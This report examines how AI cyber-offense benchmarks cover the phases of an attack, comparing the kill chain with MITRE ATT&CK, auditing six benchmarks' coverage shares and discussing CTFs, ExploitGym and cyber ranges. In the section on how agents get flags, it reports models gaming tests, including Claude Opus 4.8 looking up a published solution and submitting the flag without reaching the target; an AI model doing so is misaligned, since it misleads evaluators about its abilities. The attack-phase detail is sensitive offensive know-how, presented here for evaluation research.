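# Gaps in how AI cyber offense benchmarks cover the phases of an attack

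## Attack phases and what it means for a test to cover one

AI developers, government institutes and academic groups test language models for hacking ability, and they usually report the number of puzzles solved or machines broken into. To attack an organization, someone has to choose it, learn about its systems and staff, write or buy malicious software, set up servers, get in, move from machine to machine, and then steal or damage something. Which of these tasks does a high score show that a model can do?

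Security researchers mostly use two schemes to divide an attack into parts: the Lockheed Martin kill chain, which has seven stages in a fixed order, and MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of observed attacker behavior that groups methods by the goal they serve. "Phase" can refer to a unit of either scheme. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, draws on both and concludes that tests of AI models typically fail to cover all phases systematically. Much of the attention goes to exploiting software flaws.

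### The kill chain

The kill chain comes from three analysts at the US defense company Lockheed Martin. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense Informed by Analysis of Adversary Campaigns*, adapted it from US military targeting doctrine, in which forces find, fix, track, target, engage and assess an adversary. The word "chain" expresses the idea that a failure at any one step interrupts the whole process. They had in mind well-funded, trained groups that run intrusion campaigns over several years to obtain economic or national-security information. The seven stages are:

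1. Reconnaissance: the attacker researches possible targets and selects among them, for instance by combing websites and mailing lists for addresses and social ties.
2. Weaponization: the attacker combines a remote-access program with an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) in one deliverable file.
3. Delivery: the attacker gets the file to the target, for instance as an email attachment.
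4. Exploitation: the attacker's code starts to run, through a software flaw or because a user falls for a trick.
5. Installation: the attacker puts a backdoor on the machine in order to keep access to it.
6. Command and control: the compromised machine connects to an outside server, through which the attacker directs it.
7. Actions on objectives: the attacker does what the intrusion was for. Usually this means copying data out, but it can also mean altering data, disabling systems or using the machine as a base for reaching others.

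The kill chain was meant for defenders. Lockheed Martin's *Enhancing Cybersecurity with Cyber Kill Chain®* still presents it as a list of what adversaries must complete to reach their objective. Defenders can therefore stop an attempt by blocking one stage. Because an attacker must complete every stage, a high score on exploitation alone is weak evidence that an AI model could carry out a whole attack.

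Hutchins and colleagues made a related complaint that their own field was too preoccupied with new exploits. In their example, one group makes three intrusion attempts over seven months. In December, the defenders detect the weaponized file and block its delivery, and in doing so discover an exploit they had no protection against. In March, the group reuses that exploit but packages it differently and delivers it through new infrastructure. This gets past the defenses that worked in December, although a later layer still stops the attempt. The group got further through preparation, which a test of exploitation alone would not measure.

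*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) calls the kill chain an idealized description that real attackers do not always follow, and adds that its stages are too general to link easily to concrete defenses. The 2011 definitions also assume a malicious file, so the weaponization and delivery stages, as originally defined, do not apply to an intruder who logs in with a stolen password.

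### MITRE ATT&CK

MITRE, a US non-profit research organization, started ATT&CK in 2013. According to MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a research project on detecting intruders inside Windows company networks needed a common list of what such intruders do. The catalogue therefore began with post-compromise behavior, which follows a first foothold. A separate catalogue, PRE-ATT&CK, covered work that comes earlier in an attack, such as building tools and false personas, according to Infosec Institute's *MITRE ATT&CK® Framework Tactics*. The Enterprise catalogue now includes two tactics for that earlier work, reconnaissance and resource development.

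In ATT&CK, a tactic is the attacker's goal in performing an action, and a technique is the method. For example, credential access is the tactic of obtaining account names and passwords, and extracting stored credentials from a machine is one technique for doing so. MITRE bases ATT&CK mainly on public threat intelligence and incident reports. Unlike the kill chain, ATT&CK does not order its tactics, and an intrusion need not include all of them, so it better fits attacks that don't follow a set sequence. For the same reason, mapping a test onto ATT&CK does not show whether a model must combine tactics. The test might cover ten of them, each in a separate small task.

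The number of tactics depends on the version. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) sorted Anthropic's records of misuse by version 18, which had 14 tactics. Version 19, released in April 2026, split defense evasion into stealth and defense impairment (MITRE, *Updates*, April 2026). *A Structured Cyber Threat Intelligence Dataset Using STIX 2.1 Entities* (Das, Banik and colleagues, 2026) uses version 19.1 and so counts 15. The current version is 20, dated 13 October 2026. It has 15 Enterprise tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques, with new entries for AI-enabled methods (MITRE, *Updates*, October 2026).

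In the 150 threat reports that Das and colleagues coded, stealth received more labels than any other tactic. That count cannot be compared with a count of defense evasion under version 18, because defense evasion also includes attempts to break security tools. Reconnaissance and resource development are separate tactics in both versions.

### How the two schemes line up

*When Replay Misranks Vulnerability Patching Rules* (2025), a paper on how defenders should decide what to patch first, pairs the 14 older tactics with the seven stages. The table below shows that pairing beside the stage that best fits each tactic under the definitions of Hutchins and colleagues. The goals paraphrase MITRE's one-line definitions. The pairing predates the split of defense evasion into stealth and defense impairment, so those two tactics take its place in the table.

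| ATT&CK tactic | The attacker's goal | Stage in the 2025 pairing | Stage by the 2011 definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Gather information for planning an operation | Reconnaissance | Reconnaissance |
| Resource development | Set up the means to support an operation | Weaponization | Weaponization, in part |
| Initial access | Get into the network | Delivery | Delivery and exploitation |
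| Execution | Run malicious code | Exploitation | Exploitation |
| Persistence | Keep the foothold | Installation | Installation |
| Privilege escalation | Gain higher permissions | Installation | None of its own |
| Stealth | Hide activity or make it look normal | Installation | None of its own |
| Defense impairment | Break the tools that defenders rely on | Installation | None of its own |
| Credential access | Steal account names and passwords | Exploitation | None of its own |
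| Discovery | Learn about the environment | Delivery | None of its own |
| Lateral movement | Move through the environment | Exploitation | Actions on objectives |
| Collection | Gather the data of interest | Actions on objectives | Actions on objectives |
| Command and control | Direct compromised systems | Command and control | Command and control |
| Exfiltration | Steal data | Actions on objectives | Actions on objectives |
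| Impact | Manipulate, interrupt or destroy systems and data | Actions on objectives | Actions on objectives |

The two right-hand columns differ most on what happens inside a network. The 2025 pairing puts lateral movement under exploitation, while the 2011 text places it after all six earlier stages. A benchmark with many lateral-movement tasks would therefore appear to emphasize exploitation under the 2025 pairing and the final stage under the 2011 text. Any coverage share, meaning the percentage of a benchmark's phase labels that falls on one phase, depends on such choices.

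Weaponization has no exact counterpart in ATT&CK. The 2011 definition covers only packing an exploit and a remote-access program into a file. ATT&CK's resource development is much wider. *Investigating the Ecosystem of Offensive Information Security Tools* (2020) describes it as obtaining accounts, systems and other capabilities that help an attack. It includes renting a server or opening a false email account, neither of which is weaponization in the original sense. People who sort by the kill chain stretch weaponization to fit such activities. In their list of real attempts to misuse AI, Rodriguez and colleagues put generating fake company profiles and brainstorming for a publicity campaign under weaponization. A figure for weaponization is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which definition was used. ATT&CK's labels seem the safer choice for this part of an attack, even though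 the kill chain shows the order of events more clearly.

Planning fits awkwardly into both schemes. The kill chain includes target selection in reconnaissance. ATT&CK has no planning tactic. However, its longer description of reconnaissance, which the US cybersecurity agency CISA reproduces in *Credential Access (TA0006)*, mentions that attackers use what they gather to plan their entry and set priorities for afterwards.

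### Kinds of test

The simplest tests are knowledge questions, often multiple-choice, about topics such as attack techniques or security tools. They measure what a model can state about a phase without requiring it to carry out any part of that phase.

Capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks are security puzzles that a player solves by finding a hidden string, the flag. People designed them for competitions and teaching, and they cover cryptography, forensics and logic puzzles as well as intrusion. In *Benchmarking Practices in LLM-driven Offensive Security*, Happe and Cito (2025) point out that only a few of the 200 tasks in the NYU CTF dataset are specific to penetration testing, 19 of them on web systems.

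In a penetration-testing benchmark, a model must break into one or more deliberately vulnerable systems, as a hired security tester would. Many of these benchmarks reuse machines from CTF platforms, so they overlap with CTF benchmarks. Penetration-testing benchmarks are agentic, meaning that the model acts through tools over many steps and sees the results of its actions. CTF tasks can also be agentic.

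Cyber ranges are simulated networks of several machines where an attack can proceed through multiple steps. They are more elaborate than single puzzles and give the model more room to decide what to do next.

Uplift studies measure how much better people do at a task when they have an AI model to help them, which is closer to the way many attackers would use one. The score reflects what the person and the model do together, and the person may well carry out a phase that the model could not.

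### Supplied, exercised and scored

A test's scenario can include a phase that the test doesn't measure, so this report distinguishes three cases. Testers *supply* a phase when they give the model the result of that phase. The model *exercises* a phase when it must do the work but earns no credit for it. Testers *score* a phase when the model earns credit for it.

In one kind of task, a model is given the network address of one vulnerable machine and asked for a flag that only an administrator can read. The testers have supplied the target, so the model doesn't have to do the research that would lead an attacker to this organization and this machine. It still has to scan the machine to find out what software it runs, which exercises reconnaissance, but it gets no credit for the scan if it then fails to get in. Credit depends on the flag, which proves that the model exploited the flaw and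 gained an administrator's permissions. The task doesn't require a server, a false account or malware, so it provides no more evidence about the model's ability at resource development than if the testers had supplied those resources.

Designs of this sort are common. Happe and Cito reviewed 19 papers on AI-driven penetration testing, published between 2023 and 2025. All but two tested the model against single machines, giving it either a direct command line on the target or one network address. A command line gives the model even more than an address does, because the model starts inside the target. Anything it then looks up on that machine counts as discovery, and the test begins after the stage ATT&CK calls reconnaissance.

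All 19 papers reported success as all-or-nothing, and only six also tracked the smaller steps within a task. In an all-or-nothing test, a success implies that the model managed the phases the test exercised, at least well enough for the target machine. A failure is much less informative, because the score is zero whether the model misread the scan, chose the wrong flaw, or did everything properly until the last command.

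The papers that tracked steps did so in different ways. In one, human penetration testers went through the logs afterwards and matched the model's actions to ATT&CK tactics. AutoPenBench, a benchmark of 33 tasks, sets milestones in advance, uses a language model to check the logs against them and has people review the outcome. Happe and Cito found no shared definition of a step, which makes partial scores hard to compare between benchmarks. A phase that a model already exercises takes fairly little work to score, because the evidence is in the logs. A phase whose results are given to the model is harder to cover. To test research on an organization, the testers would have to build a mock organization with staff, websites and some systems that are no use to an attacker.

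A phase can therefore be missing because the testers supplied it, or because the model exercised it without credit. It can also be missing in substance if a benchmark scores only a small part of it. Reconnaissance is the clearest example. *Investigating the Ecosystem of Offensive Information Security Tools* distinguishes active reconnaissance, in which the attacker interacts with the target's systems, from passive reconnaissance, in which the attacker does not. A benchmark that awards points for scanning a given address can truthfully list reconnaissance as a scored phase, even if its tasks never require a model to find out who works at the target or which suppliers the target depends on.

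## How benchmarks are mapped onto attack phases, and what the mappings found

To find out which phases a benchmark covers, someone goes through its tasks and records which phases each one involves. Counting these records gives a percentage for each phase, so benchmarks with very different tasks can be compared in one table. The hard part is deciding beforehand what qualifies as a task and when a task covers a phase.

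### The mapping procedure

The mapper starts with a list of tasks. Some benchmarks treat a whole machine as one task, while others break it into steps, subtasks or vulnerabilities. One benchmark that Happe and Cito reviewed has 13 tasks containing 162 vulnerabilities. A mapper who labels its machines gets far fewer labels than one who labels its vulnerabilities.

The next step is to label each task with one or more phases, usually ATT&CK tactics. Some mappings base the labels on what the task's intended solution requires. *CritBench* (2026), for example, matches its 81 tasks on electricity substations to ATT&CK's separate catalogue for industrial control systems. Others use logs of what models did. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), a study of contests in which AI agents attacked and defended machines, takes its labels from the agents' logs. On one machine, an agent looked through files, exploited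 a public-facing application and left a backdoor on the web server, so the machine received one label for each of those techniques. Labels taken from logs can differ between models on the same task.

Who does the labelling also matters. A benchmark's designers know the intended solution, but they have some interest in showing broad coverage, and each team applies its own standard. An outsider can apply one standard to every benchmark but may have only a published description to work from.

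The mapper then counts the labels and divides:

coverage share of a phase (%) = 100 × labels on that phase ÷ labels on all phases

If 6 of a benchmark's 40 labels are for discovery, the coverage share of discovery is 15 percent. The shares of all phases add up to 100 percent, so adding tasks for one phase lowers the shares of the others. If the benchmark's designers add tasks with 20 labels, all for lateral movement, the share of discovery falls to 10 percent, although the benchmark tests discovery as much as before. A share also doesn't show how many tasks cover a phase, since 10 percent could be one task or fifty.

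### One invented task

Suppose that in a web CTF task, testers give the model the address of a small site and a machine with the usual security tools, and tell it that the flag is in a file only the site's administrator can open. The model has to probe the site, get in through a flaw, look for the file and obtain the administrator's permissions. It earns a point if it submits the flag and nothing otherwise.

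| Phase (ATT&CK tactic) | What happens in the task | State |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance: choosing and researching a target | The testers name the site | Supplied |
| Reconnaissance: probing the site | The model does this without credit | Exercised |
| Resource development | The testers provide the tools | Supplied |
| Initial access | The flag is meant to prove it | Scored |
| Discovery | The model looks for the file without credit | Exercised |
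| Privilege escalation | The flag is meant to prove it | Scored |
| Lateral movement, exfiltration and the rest | The task doesn't involve them | None |

A strict mapper would label only the two phases that the flag is meant to prove, which gives initial access and privilege escalation 50 percent each. A generous mapper would label every phase the model has to carry out, which gives reconnaissance, initial access, discovery and privilege escalation 25 percent each. Reconnaissance therefore gets either 0 or 25 percent on the same task, and neither mapping is wrong, because ATT&CK has no rule for deciding when a test covers a tactic.

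### An audit of six benchmarks

Missotten, Rimmer and colleagues, in *On the Potential of LLMs for Offensive Security* (2025), applied this procedure to six benchmarks that they considered advanced and well documented. The four researchers work at KU Leuven and the Royal Military Academy in Belgium. Their six benchmarks are:

- MHBench, a set of ten simulated networks with 25 to 50 machines each
- AutoAttacker, a set of 14 attack tasks on Linux and Windows machines
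- GoAD, a simulated Windows company network that Happe and Cito used in an earlier experiment
- 3CB, a set of 15 challenges written to match ATT&CK techniques
- NYU CTF Bench, a set of 200 competition puzzles
- AI-Pentest-Benchmark, a set of 13 vulnerable machines

For five of the six benchmarks, the auditors used ATT&CK techniques, tactics or related concepts that the designers had specified. MHBench's designers had published neither a mapping nor their code at the time, so the auditors labelled it themselves from the descriptions in its paper. The auditors put the extracted data online.

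The table gives their results in percent. The averages in the last column give each benchmark equal weight and are not part of the audit.

| ATT&CK tactic | MHBench | AutoAttacker | GoAD | 3CB | NYU CTF Bench | AI-Pentest-Benchmark | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 11 | 6 | 10 | 6 | 0 | 47 | 13.3 |
| Resource development | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Initial access | 6 | 17 | 0 | 7 | 7 | 21 | 9.7 |
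| Execution | 3 | 11 | 0 | 7 | 19 | 9 | 8.2 |
| Persistence | 0 | 11 | 0 | 7 | 11 | 0 | 4.8 |
| Privilege escalation | 21 | 11 | 0 | 13 | 12 | 15 | 12.0 |
| Defense evasion | 0 | 11 | 0 | 13 | 23 | 0 | 7.8 |
| Credential access | 7 | 11 | 40 | 7 | 16 | 7 | 14.7 |
| Discovery | 21 | 6 | 40 | 7 | 6 | 0 | 13.3 |
| Lateral movement | 11 | 6 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 5.7 |
| Collection | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 3.0 |
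| Command and control | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 1.7 |
| Exfiltration | 9 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Impact | 1 | 5 | 0 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 2.3 |

The audit describes the figures as the proportion of tasks that represent each tactic. However, the figures for each benchmark add up to exactly 100. If a task could count towards several tactics, shares of tasks would normally add up to more than 100, so these figures are shares of labels, which are the coverage shares defined above.

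Resource development has the lowest average share of the 14 tactics. It is absent from four of the six benchmarks, and AutoAttacker's 5 percent is probably a single label, because its percentages are consistent with a total of 18 labels (one label would be about 5 or 6 percent, two would be 11 and three would be 17). 3CB's percentages are consistent with 15 labels, one for each challenge. 3CB has the most even spread of the six, but if it does have 15 labels, eleven of the tactics are each represented by a single challenge.

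Reconnaissance appears to be covered much better, but most of its average comes from AI-Pentest-Benchmark, without which it drops from 13.3 to 6.6 percent. AI-Pentest-Benchmark also gives the model one machine at a time to attack, so the 47 percent is best read as a figure for scanning, not for research on an organization.

### What the auditors concluded

Missotten and colleagues draw a different lesson from the table, mainly that benchmarks cover too little of what attackers do after gaining a first foothold. To show this, they group three tactics as initial compromise (reconnaissance, resource development and initial access) and four as post-compromise (persistence, privilege escalation, lateral movement and collection). They leave the other seven tactics ungrouped because those usually begin at or shortly after the break-in and can recur throughout an intrusion.

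| Benchmark | Initial compromise (%) | Post-compromise (%) | Post-compromise plus credential access and discovery (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MHBench | 17 | 42 | 70 |
| AutoAttacker | 28 | 28 | 45 |
| GoAD | 10 | 10 | 90 |
| 3CB | 13 | 33 | 47 |
| NYU CTF Bench | 7 | 25 | 47 |
| AI-Pentest-Benchmark | 69 | 15 | 22 |

Only AI-Pentest-Benchmark has more labels on initial compromise than on post-compromise work. The auditors' conclusion therefore depends on comparing the post-compromise figures with an estimate that attackers spend about 80 percent of their time on lateral movement, rather than with the initial-compromise figures. The conclusion is only as reliable as that estimate.

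The results also depend on the grouping. The last column, which is not part of the audit, adds credential access and discovery because an intruder often steals passwords and explores a network from inside it. This raises GoAD from 10 to 90 percent. Lateral movement itself is thinly covered under either grouping. It reaches at most 11 percent, and two of the six benchmarks have none.

The auditors also judged whether the existing tasks labeled as post-compromise are realistic. In AutoAttacker, the model establishes persistence in a fairly isolated task that does not lead to movement through a network. They consider MHBench the strongest design because it links machines and runs attacks from start to finish, although it has no Windows systems. They recommend strengthening coverage of the most important tactics rather than covering all tactics equally. For instance, a benchmark that tests persistence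 should also give the model a realistic chance to move on and pursue a goal.

They do not single out resource development, though their figures show that it is nearly absent from the benchmarks. Whether this gap is a worse problem than the shortage of lateral movement depends on what attackers need help with, which a coverage table can't show.

### What the labels stand for in 3CB and NYU CTF Bench

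*Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)* (2024) was built by choosing techniques from the ATT&CK catalogue and writing a new challenge for each. Using new challenges also reduced the risk that models had memorized the solutions. In one challenge, the model has to take over a remote session, which ATT&CK classes as lateral movement, and prove it by finding a flag.

The label for such a challenge is easy to justify, because the designers chose the technique before building the challenge. However, Missotten and colleagues count only about one target machine per 3CB scenario. A model can therefore earn credit for a lateral-movement technique without mapping a network, deciding which machine is worth reaching or doing anything useful once there. The 3CB paper reported in 2024 that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet could perform reconnaissance and exploitation tasks, but in separate challenges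 rather than in a single campaign.

NYU CTF Bench started as a set of puzzles, and the ATT&CK labels were added later. According to *CyberEvolver* (2026), its 200 challenges come from the qualifying and final rounds of the CSAW competitions from 2017 to 2023. They fall into six categories. *NYU CTF Bench* (2024) describes cryptography tasks, in which the player recovers a flag from encrypted messages, and reverse-engineering tasks, in which the player works out how a program operates. Forensics tasks mimic a cybercrime investigation, with corrupted files or recorded network traffic as evidence. Investigators do this work after an attack, so it doesn't clearly fit any of an attacker's tactics.

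*CRAKEN* (2025), a paper on an AI agent that solves CTF tasks, lists technique labels for this benchmark that come from an earlier agent project. It argues that each challenge can be matched to ATT&CK techniques because CTF challenges emulate real attacks. The most common label, exploiting a flaw in software that a user runs, applies to 36 challenges. Hijacking a program's flow of execution applies to 24, exploiting a public-facing application to 17, and weakening encryption to 9.

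Some of these matches are loose. In ATT&CK, weakening encryption is something an intruder does to a victim's network equipment, but in a cryptography puzzle the author has already made the cipher weak and the player only has to break it. The hijacking label may also explain why the audit found 11 percent for persistence in NYU CTF Bench. ATT&CK has traditionally listed hijacking under persistence, privilege escalation and defense evasion, because an intruder can use it for any of them. A puzzle in which the player redirects a running program could then count towards persistence, even though the player doesn't have to keep a foothold. Missotten and colleagues similarly think the figure likely reflects how the challenges work mechanically, and not persistence as a company would encounter it.

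### Four benchmarks outside the audit

The audit does not include four other benchmarks that often come up in discussions of AI hacking ability. The placements in the last column below are inferences from task descriptions, not ATT&CK mappings by the benchmarks' developers.

| Benchmark | What the testers supply | What earns credit | Nearest phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (40 CTF tasks) | Puzzle files or a small service to attack | The flag | Exploitation in some tasks, analysis with no clear phase in others |
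| CVE-Bench (40 tasks) | A web application with a known flaw | A working attack on it | Exploitation; initial access in ATT&CK |
| CyberGym (1,507 tasks) | A software project with a known flaw | An input that triggers the flaw | Preparation for exploitation |
| ExploitGym (898 tasks) | A flaw and an input that triggers it | Running unauthorized code through that flaw | Exploitation; execution or privilege escalation in ATT&CK |

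Cybench, like NYU CTF Bench, draws its tasks from competitions. *Cybench* (2024) lists how long the first human team took to solve each puzzle, from two minutes to almost 25 hours. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025), which reuses these puzzles in a larger collection, lists the skills each one requires, including recovering data from files, studying permutations and filtering noise out of a signal. These are real security skills, but many of them don't fit into attack phases.

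Researchers disagree about whether CyberGym tests exploitation. *SecRespond* (2026) describes it as a test of vulnerability discovery and exploitation in real software projects. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) classifies it as a benchmark without exploitation, because making a program misbehave is not yet an attack. This narrower definition of exploitation seems more useful here, because a model that can crash a program has found a possible way in but hasn't gained access to anything.

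ExploitGym, from May 2026, starts where CyberGym stops. Its tasks use real vulnerabilities: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in Chrome's JavaScript engine and 193 in the Linux kernel, the core of that operating system. The model receives the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, and must turn these into an attack that runs code with permissions it should not have. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks and GPT-5.5 on 120, with a two-hour limit and standard defenses switched off. Because the testers had already chosen the target and identified the flaw, these results measure almost nothing but exploitation.

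ATT&CK complicates that placement, because it lists writing one's own exploits as a technique under resource development. A mapper could reasonably put part of ExploitGym there, since the model develops an exploit before running it against the target. The same is true of any CTF task in which a player writes an attack program. Some of the zeros for resource development may therefore come from how mappers label tasks. Labelling doesn't explain the lack of coverage for acquiring servers, opening accounts or preparing malware that will survive outside a laboratory, because these tasks require none of them.

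*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) is a position paper that reviews existing benchmarks with the aim of building better ones. It reports that they do not cover exploit chaining (combining several flaws in one attack) or command and control. The Belgian audit found that command and control has a small share in both 3CB and NYU CTF Bench. Both sources therefore find little or no coverage of command and control, and they could both be right if the paper counts only serious tests of a phase while the audit counts anything labeled with it.

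### What a flag hides

A benchmark's labels show which phases its tasks are meant to test. Whether a model gets the flag is weaker evidence of the phases tested than the labels are, because a model can do much of the work and still miss the flag, or sometimes get it by skipping the intended steps.

In *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?*, Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues (2026) measured how far agents got in attacks they didn't finish. Their benchmark, DeepRed, has ten vulnerable machines of low to moderate difficulty. They split a published solution for each machine into yes-or-no checkpoints, such as identifying a service, recovering a password, obtaining a first command line and gaining administrator permissions. One language model summarizes the log of an attempt, and another decides which checkpoints the attempt reached.

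To check this scoring, two of four human raters independently marked each of 60 logs. The raters agreed well (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement). The best pair of language models agreed with the humans at a Cohen's kappa of 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. A bad summary can remove the technical evidence before the judge sees it, and every pair that used one particular model to write the summaries scored below 0.

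Ten models made three attempts at each machine. The best, GPT-5.1 Codex Max, reached 35 percent of the checkpoints on average, and the weakest reached 5 percent. In preliminary testing, no model obtained the final administrator's flag on any of the ten machines. All-or-nothing scoring would probably have shown little or no difference between the models, even though some got much further than others.

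The logs also show that many models made progress in scanning and exploring, mostly in the first 20 of 60 permitted steps, but then got stuck repeating failing commands, starting over or losing track. The checkpoints give models credit for phases they would otherwise go through unscored. But models still receive their target's address, and Al-Kaswan and colleagues acknowledge that CTFs leave out stealth, persistence, lateral movement and live defenders.

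The researchers excluded models above a price limit, so the 35 percent figure does not measure the strongest models available in April 2026. The figure is also an average over checkpoints, so early phases count for more on machines with many early checkpoints. Each machine had a single solution path, so it needed only one series of checkpoints. On a target with several ways in, this scoring would miss progress along any route the published solution left out.

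Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, studied the reverse problem, in which models obtain flags without attacking the target. They ran six models on 240 challenges from four CTF benchmarks, including Cybench, and examined the logs of 1,435 attempts. For each of the 1,056 flags the models obtained, the researchers checked whether the log showed an attack on the target before the flag first appeared.

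It did for 72.9 percent of the flags. For another 10.9 percent, the model worked out the answer in its reasoning without running anything, and human reviewers confirmed the derivation. Solving a cryptography puzzle this way can be legitimate. The remaining 16.2 percent had neither kind of support. In most of those cases (151), the flag was exposed somewhere the model could read it without an attack. In 17, the model remembered the answer or looked it up.

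In one attempt on a Cybench web challenge, Claude Opus 4.8 could not connect to the target because of a network fault. It searched for the competition organizers' public files, found a written solution that included the flag, and submitted it. A scoreboard would record this as initial access to a web server, although the model never reached the server.

The share of flags that lacked support varied by benchmark. It was 31.0 percent on Cybench and 8.6 percent on CTFTiny, the lowest of the four. When Milner and colleagues counted only flags backed by an executed attack, every model's score fell by 17 to 23 percent, and the ranking of the models changed. The correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.60 overall and close to zero on one of the four benchmarks. This rule is somewhat harsh because it also excludes the confirmed derivations. If those are included, about 84 percent of the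 flags count.

Language models made these judgments. In a blind check of 92 cases, security researchers agreed with 93.5 percent of the verdicts that an attack had taken place and 86.7 percent of the verdicts that the log showed no attack. The unsupported share is therefore less certain than the supported share.

Milner and colleagues also sorted each step in the logs by phase, using a standard for penetration testers instead of ATT&CK. Reconnaissance made up 52 percent of the steps, looking for vulnerabilities 19 percent, exploitation 15 percent, and all later phases together less than 2 percent. The audit assigns no reconnaissance to NYU CTF Bench, a similar collection, but it classifies challenges by what they are meant to test rather than by the steps models take. A CTF task can consist mostly of reconnaissance and give no credit for it. The most common technique was probing a service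 that the testers had already pointed out, so the 52 percent doesn't show that models researched targets from scratch.

In ExploitGym, Wang and colleagues count a success only if the model captures the flag and a separate AI judge finds that it used the flaw the testers had supplied. Claude Mythos Preview captured 226 flags but had 157 successes, and GPT-5.5 captured 210 but had 120. In many of the cases where a captured flag didn't count as a success, the model had carried out a real attack through a different flaw that it found while working on the task. Success counts alone therefore understate what those models could do, while flag counts mix discovery with exploitation, which the benchmark's designers wanted to keep apart by supplying the flaw.

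### How far the mappings can be trusted

A second person or model can test whether labels are consistent by assigning them again. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026), an audit of benchmarks for attacks on language models themselves, used a second AI model to reclassify 200 attacks. It found 94.5 percent agreement on what each attack was aimed at, and the main gaps did not change. The MHBench labels would be worth checking the same way, since the auditors had only written descriptions to work from. The check would not remove the disagreement between strict and generous mappers, because two people who share a loose definition will agree with each other.

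Changing a handful of labels could shift these figures by a few percentage points, enough to reverse the order of exfiltration and impact or to double AutoAttacker's share for resource development. Resource development would still not be a well-tested phase, because its share is low in all six benchmarks, and several different teams assigned the labels.

Phase labels don't show how hard a task is. Wang and colleagues repeated the successful ExploitGym attempts with the standard defenses switched on, and Claude Mythos Preview's successes fell from 157 to 45 and GPT-5.5's from 120 to 21. The vulnerabilities were the same, so any phase labels would have been too. In *CritBench*, the easier tasks are mostly discovery and collection, while the harder ones are mostly impact and evasion. A model that does badly on impact there may be weak at that phase or at hard tasks of any kind.

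The count also doesn't measure how phases depend on one another. In an intrusion, a password found on one machine may become useful much later on another, and the attacker has to remember it and recognize where it can be used. A model that succeeds 80 percent of the time on each of five separate phases will complete all five only 33 percent of the time if its failures are independent. The rate could be lower if mistakes in one phase make the next harder, or higher if the model can notice a failure and go back.

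*Autonomous Adversary* (2026) describes a persistent trade-off between rigorous measurement and operational realism. Single tasks are easy to label and repeat but break the links between phases, while networks with many machines, such as those in cyber ranges, preserve more of the links but are harder to score. Missotten and colleagues accept that a mapping misses such links and that good coverage does not make a benchmark a good test, but they still regard some form of mapping as the minimum for comparing benchmarks. They also recommend that designers publish a standard description of the test environment, because many omit details outsiders need to check the labels.

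## What cyber ranges and tests on real systems add

CTF puzzles and single vulnerable machines each cover only part of an attack. In 2026, several groups published results from tests that combine some of these parts or use real targets instead of invented ones. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI models, runs two cyber ranges called The Last Ones and Cooling Tower. *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) presents an open benchmark from Fudan University that combines real web applications with simulated company networks. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, built the benchmark described in *FrontierCyber*, which uses real phones, databases and other products. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by the US consulting firm Booz Allen, introduces the Cyber Weapon Index, which ranks models by how far they get through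 a company network and how well they find software flaws.

| Test | Where the model starts | What the testers supply | What earns credit | Where it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones and Cooling Tower | Inside the network | The network, access to it and the goal | Each completed step | Takeover of a company network; an attack on industrial control systems |
| AgentCyberRange, web exploitation | Outside a web application | The application's address and attack tools | Each listed flaw that the model proves it can exploit | The proof |
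| AgentCyberRange, post-exploitation | At an entry machine | That machine's address and attack tools | Each machine the model takes over | Control of the attack path |
| FrontierCyber | Varies, for instance in a phone app without special permissions | The system, the objective, the access and the tools | The objective, with partial progress recorded separately | The objective, such as reading a protected file |
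| Cyber Weapon Index, intrusion score | Outside the network, or with a working login | The network, the goal and an attacker's machine | Progress through seven stages | Administrator control of the network |
| Cyber Weapon Index, vulnerability score | At a compiled program | The program | Flaws found in it | The finding |

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The Last Ones simulates a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. A complete attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Cooling Tower covers industrial control systems and has seven steps. In both ranges, the flaws form a chain, so a model has to use what it gains in one step to reach the next.

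AISI's descriptions of where the attack starts in its ranges seem to conflict. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) describes The Last Ones as running from initial reconnaissance to full network takeover, which suggests that the model starts outside the network. But the post limits its conclusion to networks that an attacker has already entered. Two later AISI posts are clearer. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* states that initial access has already happened in both ranges, and *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* states that the attack chains start at the point of initial network access.

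None of the three posts lists the reconnaissance steps. Since the model starts inside the network, these steps presumably consist of finding machines and services there, which counts as discovery. Anyone who mapped The Last Ones to tactics based on the word "reconnaissance" in the April post would probably credit it with a tactic it doesn't test.

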